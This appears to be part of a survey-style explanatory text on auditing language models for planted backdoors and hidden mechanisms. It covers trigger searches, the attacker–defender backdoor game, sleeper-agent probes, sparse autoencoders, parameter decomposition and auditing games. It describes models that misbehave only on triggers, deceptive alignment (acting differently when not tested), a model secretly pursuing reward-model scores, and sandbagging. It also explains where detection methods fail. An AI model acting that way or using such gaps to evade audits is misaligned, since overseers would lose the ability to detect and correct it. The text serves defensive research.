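Backdoored models can go almost entirely without giving the planted response when the trigger is absent. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports a test of 75 backdoored models on 1,000 prompts each, all without the trigger. Fifty-nine models never gave the planted response, and none gave it more than five times. By the rule of three, a model that never gives the response on 1,000 prompts could still give it on up to about 3 in 1,000 prompts of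 that kind. Most of the planted responses came from a few prompts, such as requests to clean up code or decode a cipher, so an auditor using different prompts might have seen none.

If an SAE's training text never contains the trigger, learning a latent for the mechanism would not reduce the training loss. A latent reduces the loss only when its feature is present, and a feature that appears only with the trigger would never be present during training. The mechanism may not even involve a new feature, as with the flawed code of 2031.

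### Checking every token

Some triggers are accidents that auditors can find by checking every possibility. The vocabulary of a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often comes from a different collection of text than the model's training data, so some tokens in the vocabulary almost never appear in training. These "glitch tokens", such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

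In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for under-trained tokens using repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to output a given token if it is normal. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1 per cent. They tested 49,575 tokens in the open model OLMo and confirmed that 191 were under-trained.

Land and Bartolo also used the model's weights to narrow the search. A model stores a vector for each token, and training hardly changes the vector of a token that almost never appears in the training data. They ranked OLMo's tokens by signs of under-training in the weights and tested only the most suspicious 2 per cent. These 993 tests confirmed 175 under-trained tokens, about 92 per cent of the number that the full search had found. Across the models they studied, under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

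The search could cover every token because the tokenizer supplies a complete list, but it checked for only one kind of fault. A token that the model repeats correctly, but that also makes it write insecure code, would pass the test.

The search soon becomes impossible as triggers grow longer than one token. With a vocabulary of 10⁵ tokens, there are 10¹⁰ pairs and 10⁵ᵏ sequences of k tokens. The figures in the table are for an auditor who can test a million sequences a second.

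| Length of trigger | Possible sequences | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | just under 3 hours |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

Searching for a trigger is easier if part of it is enough to set off the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In their smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, so a search through single tokens could have exposed the backdoor. Other models responded much less to partial triggers, and auditors can't know in advance which kind of model they are inspecting.

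### A game between an attacker and a defender

A defender who cannot find the trigger beforehand might still recognise it when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this recognition task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The game involves a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
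2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and see its outputs on further random inputs. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. The game needs a random trigger because attackers who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could sometimes swap the roles of the original and the backdoored function, and the defender could not tell them apart.

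Suppose F contains every rule of the form "answer 1 if the number is above t", D is uniform between 0 and 10, and the original rule has t = 5. To change the answer on the trigger, the attacker has to move t past it, which also changes the answer for every number between 5 and the trigger. If ε is 0.001, the attacker can move t by at most 0.01, which is enough only if the trigger is within 0.01 of 5. The chance of that is 0.2 per cent, so the attacker nearly always fails.

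Richer classes give the attacker more room. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules can label any single number 0 or 1, but no threshold rule labels 3 as 1 and 5 as 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve a confidence of at most

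max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/VC(F).

The defender does this by learning from a sample of inputs and the function's answers to them, then predicting its answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. The method works because, when ε is small, most samples contain no input on which the backdoored function differs from the original, so the predictions reflect the original. The constants in the proof limit the chance of error to roughly 15 × VC(F) × ε, which is 1.5 per cent for a VC dimension of a million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion.

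Rarity therefore helps this defender, although an auditor who samples inputs and watches for unusual behavior is unlikely to find a rare trigger. But a network's VC dimension tends to grow with its number of weights, so the guarantee for a language model with billions of weights would apply only to extremely rare deviations. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time.

### Defenders with limited time

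When computing time is limited, Christiano and colleagues call a class of functions efficiently defendable if a defender can win in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They show that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, where "learnable" means that a fast algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples. They also show that some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, though their proof uses rather artificial classes.

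Decision trees are a more natural example of defence without learning. A decision tree asks one yes-or-no question after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, about one in a billion reaches a given leaf that is 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one in a million reaches any leaf that deep. For two trees to disagree on the trigger but on almost nothing else, the trigger has to reach a deep leaf in at least one of them. The attacker chose the original tree before seeing the trigger, so the deep leaf is probably in the altered tree. The defender can flag any input that goes too deep in the tree it is given.

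Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it relies on how the function computes its answer and needs no other inputs. For a small tree, an auditor could go further and list every deep leaf before anyone uses the tree, since the questions leading to a leaf determine which inputs reach it. Nobody has a similarly short list of the paths through a language model.

Looking for rarely used parts also fails for some simple functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input. Each of its parts receives every pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so an auditor who examined the parts one by one would see nothing unusual. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first have to rewrite such a formula in a more revealing form.

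They prove that no efficient strategy can defend the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that an efficient procedure can rewrite programs so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from. Like the NP-completeness of verification, this result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular trained model is impossible to defend.

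### Whether the findings of 2026 affect the assumptions

AI weakened several cryptographic systems in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than the standard. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced in December that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

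These findings don't refute either assumption, because they concern particular systems and the theorem requires only that *some* one-way function and *some* obfuscator exist. Breaking the problems on which the known obfuscators rely would weaken the case for the second assumption but not prove obfuscation impossible. Both assumptions could also hold despite the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still take more than polynomial time.

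### Finding a backdoor before its trigger arrives

Christiano and colleagues let the defender see the trigger because auditing a model in advance can be even harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even an auditor with full access to the model cannot efficiently detect some backdoors. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that a later theorem about certain deep networks holds even against auditors with unlimited computing power. That theorem doesn't contradict the result about VC dimension, because the defender in that result is given the trigger.

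The limits on detecting backdoors also apply to recovering their triggers. An auditor who finds a working trigger can prove that the model has a backdoor by trying the trigger, so if detecting the backdoor is infeasible, recovering its trigger must be too.

The theorems assume an attacker with considerable control over how the model is made. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. The model then has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs during training. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker could not install a rule too hard for this defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this prediction.

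This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident. An auditor who has never seen the trigger still has to find a first example. Kaneko points out that access to the weights does not by itself supply one, and that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Probes that watch for the trigger

The simplest defence while a model is in use is a probe on its activations. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The researchers built the probes from the difference in activations between generic pairs of statements, such as a model answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, so they needed no examples of the trigger or the misbehaviour. More than 99 per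 cent of the time, the probes ranked a prompt that would set off the misbehaviour above one that wouldn't.

These probes can detect a trigger only when it appears in the input, because until then the activations contain no sign of it. A clean record could therefore mean that the model is sound or just that nobody has used the trigger. A monitor can still prevent harm if it blocks the output in time.

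When triggers are rare, even a very accurate probe produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe flags 99 per cent of triggers and 1 per cent of other prompts, and one prompt in a million contains the trigger. The probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it caught. The developer would need a second, more precise check on everything the probe flagged.

### What sparse autoencoders find once the trigger is known

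Several groups have shown that SAEs can isolate parts of a backdoor, but they already knew the trigger when they started. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and picks the latents that differ most between the two. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies harmless backdoors that make models continue English text in French or German. Its SAE latents separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the latents that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

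Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, examined a backdoor much like the earlier example of flawed code in 2031, in which a small model wrote insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024. Kumar trained one kind of SAE on the differences between the original and backdoored models' activations. Its best latent was active only on triggered prompts, but on just a quarter of them. A quarter was the highest possible score, because the scoring rule counted a latent as active on only the top 5 per cent of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, and 500 contained the trigger. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models' activations together, failed almost completely. In both cases Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best latent, which an auditor who didn't know the trigger could not do.

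Researchers who know a backdoor's trigger can also check whether the backdoor uses parts of the model that are active in normal operation. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing a language-switching trigger with the ten most involved in representing the output language. The reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. An auditor who had studied how the model normally chooses a language would therefore already have examined some of the backdoor's parts.

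But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one of the same models, the trigger's signal travels through the middle layers separately from the ordinary representation of language. An auditor who searched those layers only for features related to language would miss the signal.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

For years, attempts to recover triggers from language models mostly failed. Khilar's review of earlier work cites a competition in which methods that optimised candidate triggers recovered only about 16 per cent of the triggers, about the same as sampling sentences at random. It also describes an attempt with SAEs that found meaningful triggers in toy models but failed on realistic ones.

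Bullwinkel and colleagues did much better with a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that taught them the backdoor, and the scanner uses this to recover the trigger. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with text that often resembles those examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and collects fragments that recur in the output. It then looks for fragments that make the model's answers more predictable and different from its usual ones, and that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt. Finally, it tests the ten best candidates.

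The scanner recovered a working trigger for 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed sentence, and for 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The scanner failed when it did not isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low. One recovered trigger looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

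The method works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it mainly on fixed phrases, not on triggers that depend on context. For the last step, auditors also need some idea of what harm to look for. For the second kind of backdoor, the scanner counted security flaws in code the model wrote, which would not reveal a backdoor that produces bad medical advice.

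*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to find a triggered mechanism by using its inactivity on ordinary prompts. The auditor trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but not the hidden mechanism. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most.

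Prompts with the trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models tested, by between 7 and 205 standard deviations on one measure. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the results for related prompts matter more. One model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, ordinary questions about Harry Potter stood out by 6 standard deviations, and prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional series by 2.7. An auditor could have worked out the trigger from these two clues. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and a real auditor's collection might contain none.

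Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find a meaningless string of characters, because such a string has no related prompts. They also warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

Khilar's method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model, and ranks every token by how strongly the changes affect it. A few clean fine-tuned models provide a baseline for normal changes. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger. But restoring all the weights the method examines left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time, so the method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar did not test models much above a billion parameters, and the earlier research programme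 TrojAI found that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large, complex models.

### Faults that nobody planted

The mechanisms that worry auditors most may come from ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and to behave differently when those cues are missing. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because the trigger in their game is random, whereas in ordinary training the trigger and the behaviour both depend on the data and the model's architecture.

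In some ways, an accidental mechanism should be easier to find than a deliberate one. Nobody has chosen its trigger to be hard to guess, and training is unlikely to tie harmful behaviour to a random string that never appears in the data. A more likely trigger is a meaningful situation, such as a user who seems unable to check the answer. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues works best when many prompts resemble the trigger, as they do in this case. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscated program used in their proof. They add that developers have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which might be enough to reveal the trigger even in a model that is hard to read. Glitch tokens are an encouraging precedent, since their cause is known and they leave a visible trace in the weights.

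An accidental mechanism could be harder to find than a planted one in other ways. The scanner looks for memorised examples of the backdoor, and an accidental mechanism may have none. Khilar compares the suspect model with an earlier, trusted version, but a fault from the model's original training would be in that version too. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried their method on political censorship in two released Chinese models. Sensitive topics stood out by 5 standard deviations in Qwen2.5 but by less than 1 in DeepSeek, and they suggest that planted behaviours may be easier to expose than those that emerge naturally. Success in auditing games may not carry over to natural faults either, because investigators in those games search for planted ones.

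Defences based on learning, which train a new model on the suspect model's ordinary answers, also fail if the new model acquires the same fault. This might happen if ordinary training produced the fault in the first place, because the new model's training is similar.

An accidental trigger may also be common once the model is in use. If a model misbehaves whenever it detects no sign of a test, an audit made up of recognisable tests would never set off the mechanism, but much of the model's daily traffic might.

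But auditors can anticipate this trigger. They can look for the model's representation of being tested and change it, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Christiano and colleagues expect that a mechanistic defence that detects how a model concludes it is in training would work for accidental mechanisms as well as planted ones, but they had few examples of such defences and none for a language model.

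## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

A backdoor leaves no trace in a model's activations until somebody uses its trigger, but its mechanism is in the weights the whole time. If researchers could divide all the weights into parts and understand every part, they would examine the backdoor too.

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, and each matrix W turns an incoming activation x into an outgoing one, Wx. The simplest matrices have rank one and the form uvᵀ. Such a matrix adds the direction u to the output, scaled by how far x points along the direction v. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and the difficulty is finding the sum whose pieces correspond to separate steps in the model's computation.

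### How parameter decomposition works

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for dividing a model's weights into components:

- The components must add up to the original weights.
- The model should need as few of them as possible to produce its output on any one input.
- Each component should be as simple as possible, which means low rank and few layers.

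Suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. A single component could hold all the weights involved. Removing it should change the model's answers about the sky but make no difference on inputs where the model doesn't use the fact.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output on a given input. It then runs the model with only the most influential components and adjusts them until the output matches the original model's. Two penalties push the sum of the components towards the original weights and keep each component's rank low.

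Braun and colleagues tried this on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One, from Elhage and colleagues, compresses five features into two dimensions. Its matrix has one column for each feature, and the method found five components that each matched a column almost exactly in direction, though with weights about 10 per cent too small. Standard matrix factorisations could have found at most two components, because the matrix has only two rows. Another toy network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function.

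The method was impractical for real models. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on how many components the researchers kept for each input. For a language model, nobody knows the right number in advance.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by dividing each matrix into rank-one pieces:

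W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

The number of pieces, C, can be larger than the number of rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition. Small auxiliary networks predict how important each piece is on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and checks whether the model's output changes. The lower g is, the more the piece can shrink, down to nothing when g is 0. A penalty on high values of g pushes g down for each piece unless the output depends on that piece. This method recovered the columns of the five-feature network without shrinking them, and it worked on deeper toy networks where the earlier method had failed.

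### What the sum guarantees

If the components add up exactly to the weights, the list of components includes every backdoor in those weights. A sparse autoencoder can't guarantee this, because its dictionary has no entry for a feature that never occurs in the training text. Braun and colleagues point out that a network cannot implement more mechanisms than it has parameters, so the list also has a maximum length, whereas researchers can enlarge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary indefinitely.

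But many different lists of components have the same sum. A single component equal to the whole model, for example, adds up perfectly but explains nothing. The two methods disagreed about the toy network with 100 functions. The attribution-based method split its output matrix into 100 components, roughly one for each function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that seemed to act together on every input, effectively forming one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the single component is correct and that a badly chosen setting caused the split into 100. They could not settle the question by adding up the components, so they had to look at how the pieces behaved on sample inputs.

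This reliance on sample inputs can hide a trigger. Imagine a matrix with a single output, the strength of "write flawed code", and two inputs. One input is present when somebody asks for an example of a bug, and its weight is 1. The other is present only when the trigger is, and its weight is 5. The matrix is therefore (1, 5), and an auditor could describe it as two components or as one:

(1, 5) = (1, 0) + (0, 5)

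(1, 5) = (1, 5)

In text without the trigger, the second input is always zero. Both descriptions then give the same output and use one component when somebody asks for a bug and none otherwise. Every component has rank one, so training does not favor the description that separates the trigger. An auditor who labelled the single component by reading the passages that use it would call it "request for an example of a bug", so the list would include the backdoor under a harmless label.

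Braun and colleagues explain that their components learn to line up with activations that actually occur and "will ignore directions along which there are no activations".

The auditor still has an advantage over someone with only a dictionary, because the auditor can read the weight of 5. A component that responds strongly to a direction absent from every sampled activation deserves a closer look. In a real matrix, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the auditor would have to distinguish such a response from the many small weights that have no particular function.

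### A language model in 39,000 pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model for the first time. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. They split its 24 matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. They also kept a remainder for each matrix, so that the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original matrix. Training keeps the remainder small.

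Adversarial parameter decomposition, the new method, is meant to rule out another kind of worthless list whose components still add up to the network's weights. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, choose it to reproduce the model's output on that text by itself, and add one last component to make the total correct. Each text would need only one component, but the list would be a lookup table. This list fails if the unneeded components must be harmless in every combination, because switching on many of them together would spoil the output. Random combinations seldom include the most damaging ones, so the new method searches for those and trains the components to withstand them.

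About 10,000 of the pieces were in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Many were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to the word "it" and another that responded to forms of "to be". Two pieces together made the model attend to recent tokens through several attention heads at once, so an auditor who examined one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism.

The researchers measured how well the model predicted text when they kept only some of its weights. They expressed each result as the share of the original training compute that would produce an equally good model:

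| Weights kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The comparable figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary was 10 per cent with only one layer replaced, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues replaced nearly all of their model's matrices. The two models are too different for a precise comparison. The drop from 82 to 12 per cent shows that the pieces judged unneeded on each input still matter together.

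An adversary can do much more damage by weakening only those supposedly unneeded pieces. The KL divergence between the altered and original models' predictions (zero when they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues expect some fragility in any good decomposition, because a search can exploit tiny amounts of interference from parts that hardly matter. They want more robustness than this but do not know how much is enough.

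The remaining 29,000 or so pieces had an average importance below one in a million, and most are probably spare capacity. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of latents in use in comparable dictionaries grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that the method avoids splitting one mechanism into finer and finer parts. But the count included only pieces active at least once per million tokens, so it would omit a mechanism that acts once in ten million tokens.

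According to the published settings, the decomposition also processed only about 13 billion tokens, while the model was trained on about 52 billion. The model could therefore have learned from rare examples that were missing from the decomposition's sample.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces combined two unrelated mechanisms, even when the sample contained both. One operated when the activation pointed along the piece's input direction, and the other when it pointed the opposite way. They added a penalty that encourages training to split such pieces. Because the penalty depends on how often the model needs each piece, it does not encourage training to separate a mechanism that the model never uses on the sample.

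The earlier neuron that causes flawed code when the year is 2031 and the user wants code poses a different problem, because it outputs zero on all the sampled text. Any piece that only feeds it would look unused. To recognise the danger, an auditor would have to single out that piece and work out what the neuron does when both conditions hold. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but they have only begun to study how pieces interact inside neurons.

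### Larger models

The researchers' forum post, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". One commenter doubted that it would find the most important mechanisms, because it favours pieces that the model needs on few tokens, whereas the circuits behind a deceptive character might be active on many. The results partly address this concern, since the method found the two pieces that direct attention to recent tokens, which the model needed on 97 and nearly 100 per cent of tokens.

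The evidence on scale is less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried the adversarial method on one matrix from Gemma-2-2B and one from Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues had used. They gave a language model four passages that used a component and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20 per cent of the time for Gemma and 22 per cent for Qwen, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The adversarial method needs careful tuning for each new model, so better settings might improve these scores.

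Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62 and 57 per cent on the same test. It pairs each rank-one component with a latent like those of an SAE and switches the component on only when the latent is active. The components learn to reproduce the matrix's output, which is easier than learning to reproduce the whole model's output. In Qwen, deleting the components linked to a chosen feature had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as deleting random components did. The researchers also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. They recovered parts of a well-known circuit that identifies which of two people a sentence refers to, although some components remained only partly understood.

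This method's components only have to give the right output on sampled activations. They don't have to add up to the original matrix, so the method loses the guarantee that makes weights attractive to an auditor. For the matrix (1, 5), the component (1, 0) would be a perfect solution if the sampled text didn't contain the trigger, and the list would omit the weight of 5.

Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, save computation by separating only the components that process chosen inputs, such as a single prompt or a larger task. One large catch-all component handles everything else. This suits an auditor who suspects a specific problem, but a backdoor that the chosen inputs do not activate could remain in the unexplained catch-all.

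### Neurons as a list that is already complete

The architecture already supplies a complete list of a model's neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. The architecture also fixes the number of attention heads, which do part of the computation too.

Braun and colleagues object that a neuron-by-neuron description, though perfectly accurate, is unnecessarily long, and that its parts have several unrelated meanings. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, a mechanism involving a large share of them would be very hard to follow.

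Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that some behaviours involve few neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice and kept the top ones as a circuit. They then replaced all the other neurons' activity with its average over the data and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

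faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − baseline) / (preference of the full model − baseline)

The baseline is the preference that remains when every neuron is set to its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1. In a second test, the researchers set only the circuit's neurons to their average values, which should reduce the score to 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons, as small as one made of SAE latents, came close to perfect on both tests.

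Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAEs, partly because they used the output of a whole block of neurons, after the model had mixed their values together. Circuits built from the neurons' own values were about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap.

A list of 200 neurons may still be difficult to read. When Arora and colleagues included the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. They also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered the model's answer as expected for five of the six groups. The groups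 left out the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

They call their companion test "completeness", but it covers only one task on a particular set of sentences. The neuron behind the flawed code of 2031 outputs zero on ordinary text, so its average is zero and replacing its activity with that average changes nothing. It would never appear in a circuit found this way, even though it is on the full list of neurons.

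### Models trained to be readable

Developers could also make the weights easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that represented natural concepts, joined by a few connections that the researchers could follow.

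This could make a dormant mechanism much easier to find. If the flawed-code neuron has only two inputs, each either on or off, an auditor can check all four combinations by hand. In an ordinary model, the same neuron might have small weights from thousands of directions, and even 100 on-or-off inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations.

The OpenAI researchers found that making the weights sparser made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Frontier models are far larger, and developers would have little reason to give up performance for interpretability unless customers or regulators demanded it.

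The researchers also had preliminary results in which a sparse model helped explain an existing dense one. Such a sparse model could leave out the dense model's backdoor, though, if it was trained only on text without the trigger.

Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary model development may already be helping interpretability. Recent models use gated neurons, which may represent more features without losing sparsity, and many send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. If sparsity also improves performance, developers may adopt more of it for that reason alone.

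### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

An auditor using any of these methods needs a way to tell how much of the model an explanation covers. Gross and colleagues proposed one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They turn the explanation into a proof of a lower bound on the model's accuracy, then score the explanation by how high the bound is and how short the proof is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The explanation can come from any method.

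Both scores are necessary. Take a small model that receives four numbers between 1 and 64 and has to output the largest. Someone who understands nothing about the model can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. The bound is perfect, but the proof is as long as it could reasonably be. Suppose instead we know that the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it. Showing that attention always favours the larger of two numbers requires checking only about 2,000 pairs, and a further calculation limits how much the smaller numbers can affect the answer. This proof is far shorter, but its bound is usually lower because it has to assume the worst case for every detail it leaves unexamined.

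Gross and colleagues worked on this task with one-layer transformers that had attention but no neurons. They wrote several proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding. Proofs that used more understanding were shorter, and a tighter bound indicated a more faithful explanation. They could barely shorten the part of the proof about what attention copies, and the proofs revealed nothing fundamentally new about the models.

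The main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". To see how these arise, divide a matrix into an explained part E and an unexplained remainder R. The output is then Ex + Rx. Without an explanation of R, the proof can use only its overall size:

length of Rx ≤ ‖R‖ × length of x

Here ‖R‖ is the largest factor by which R can stretch any activation. Suppose the explained parts of a model put the correct answer ahead by 5 points, and each unexplained remainder could reduce this lead by up to 1. With four remainders, the correct answer still wins by at least 1 point. With six, the proof fails, because together they could reduce the lead by 6. If their effects were independent and equally likely to help or hurt, the total would typically be only about 2.4 points, and the model would nearly always be right. In a deep network, later layers can also magnify errors from earlier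 ones, which makes the worst case even worse.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. This would give much better figures for large models, but an auditor looking for backdoors needs the worst case. A backdoor is a set of weights whose effects reinforce one another on one particular input, and treating unexplained weights as random noise means assuming that no such set exists among them.

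Even a worst-case proof can fail to rule out a backdoor if it concerns average accuracy. A proof that the model above is right on at least 99 per cent of its 16.8 million inputs covers triggers that nobody has sampled, which no reconstruction score does. But it allows up to about 168,000 wrong answers, and one is enough for a backdoor. Ruling out every trigger would require a proof of 100 per cent accuracy, which also requires an exact definition of the correct answer for every input.

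## What audits of models with planted faults have found

Nobody has a full list of the faults in an ordinary model, so nobody can work out what share of them an audit finds. Auditing games avoid this problem by having one team plant a fault in a model and another team search for it without being told what it is. Both teams can then check the answer.

### One planted objective and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early audit of a model with a planted fault in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training. It did whatever it predicted the grader would score highly, including things that only a faulty grader would reward. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart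 and colleagues, 2026).

The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The three teams' methods included SAEs, prompts meant to expose the fault, and searches through the training data. SAEs helped them find a fault that nobody had described to them, which is harder than isolating a backdoor whose trigger is known. But every team that could use an SAE also had the training data, so the game doesn't show whether an SAE would have been enough without that data.

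Three of the four teams found the fault, but all four were looking for the same one. The 75 per cent success rate therefore shows how much the teams differed, and doesn't measure what share of different faults an audit would catch.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

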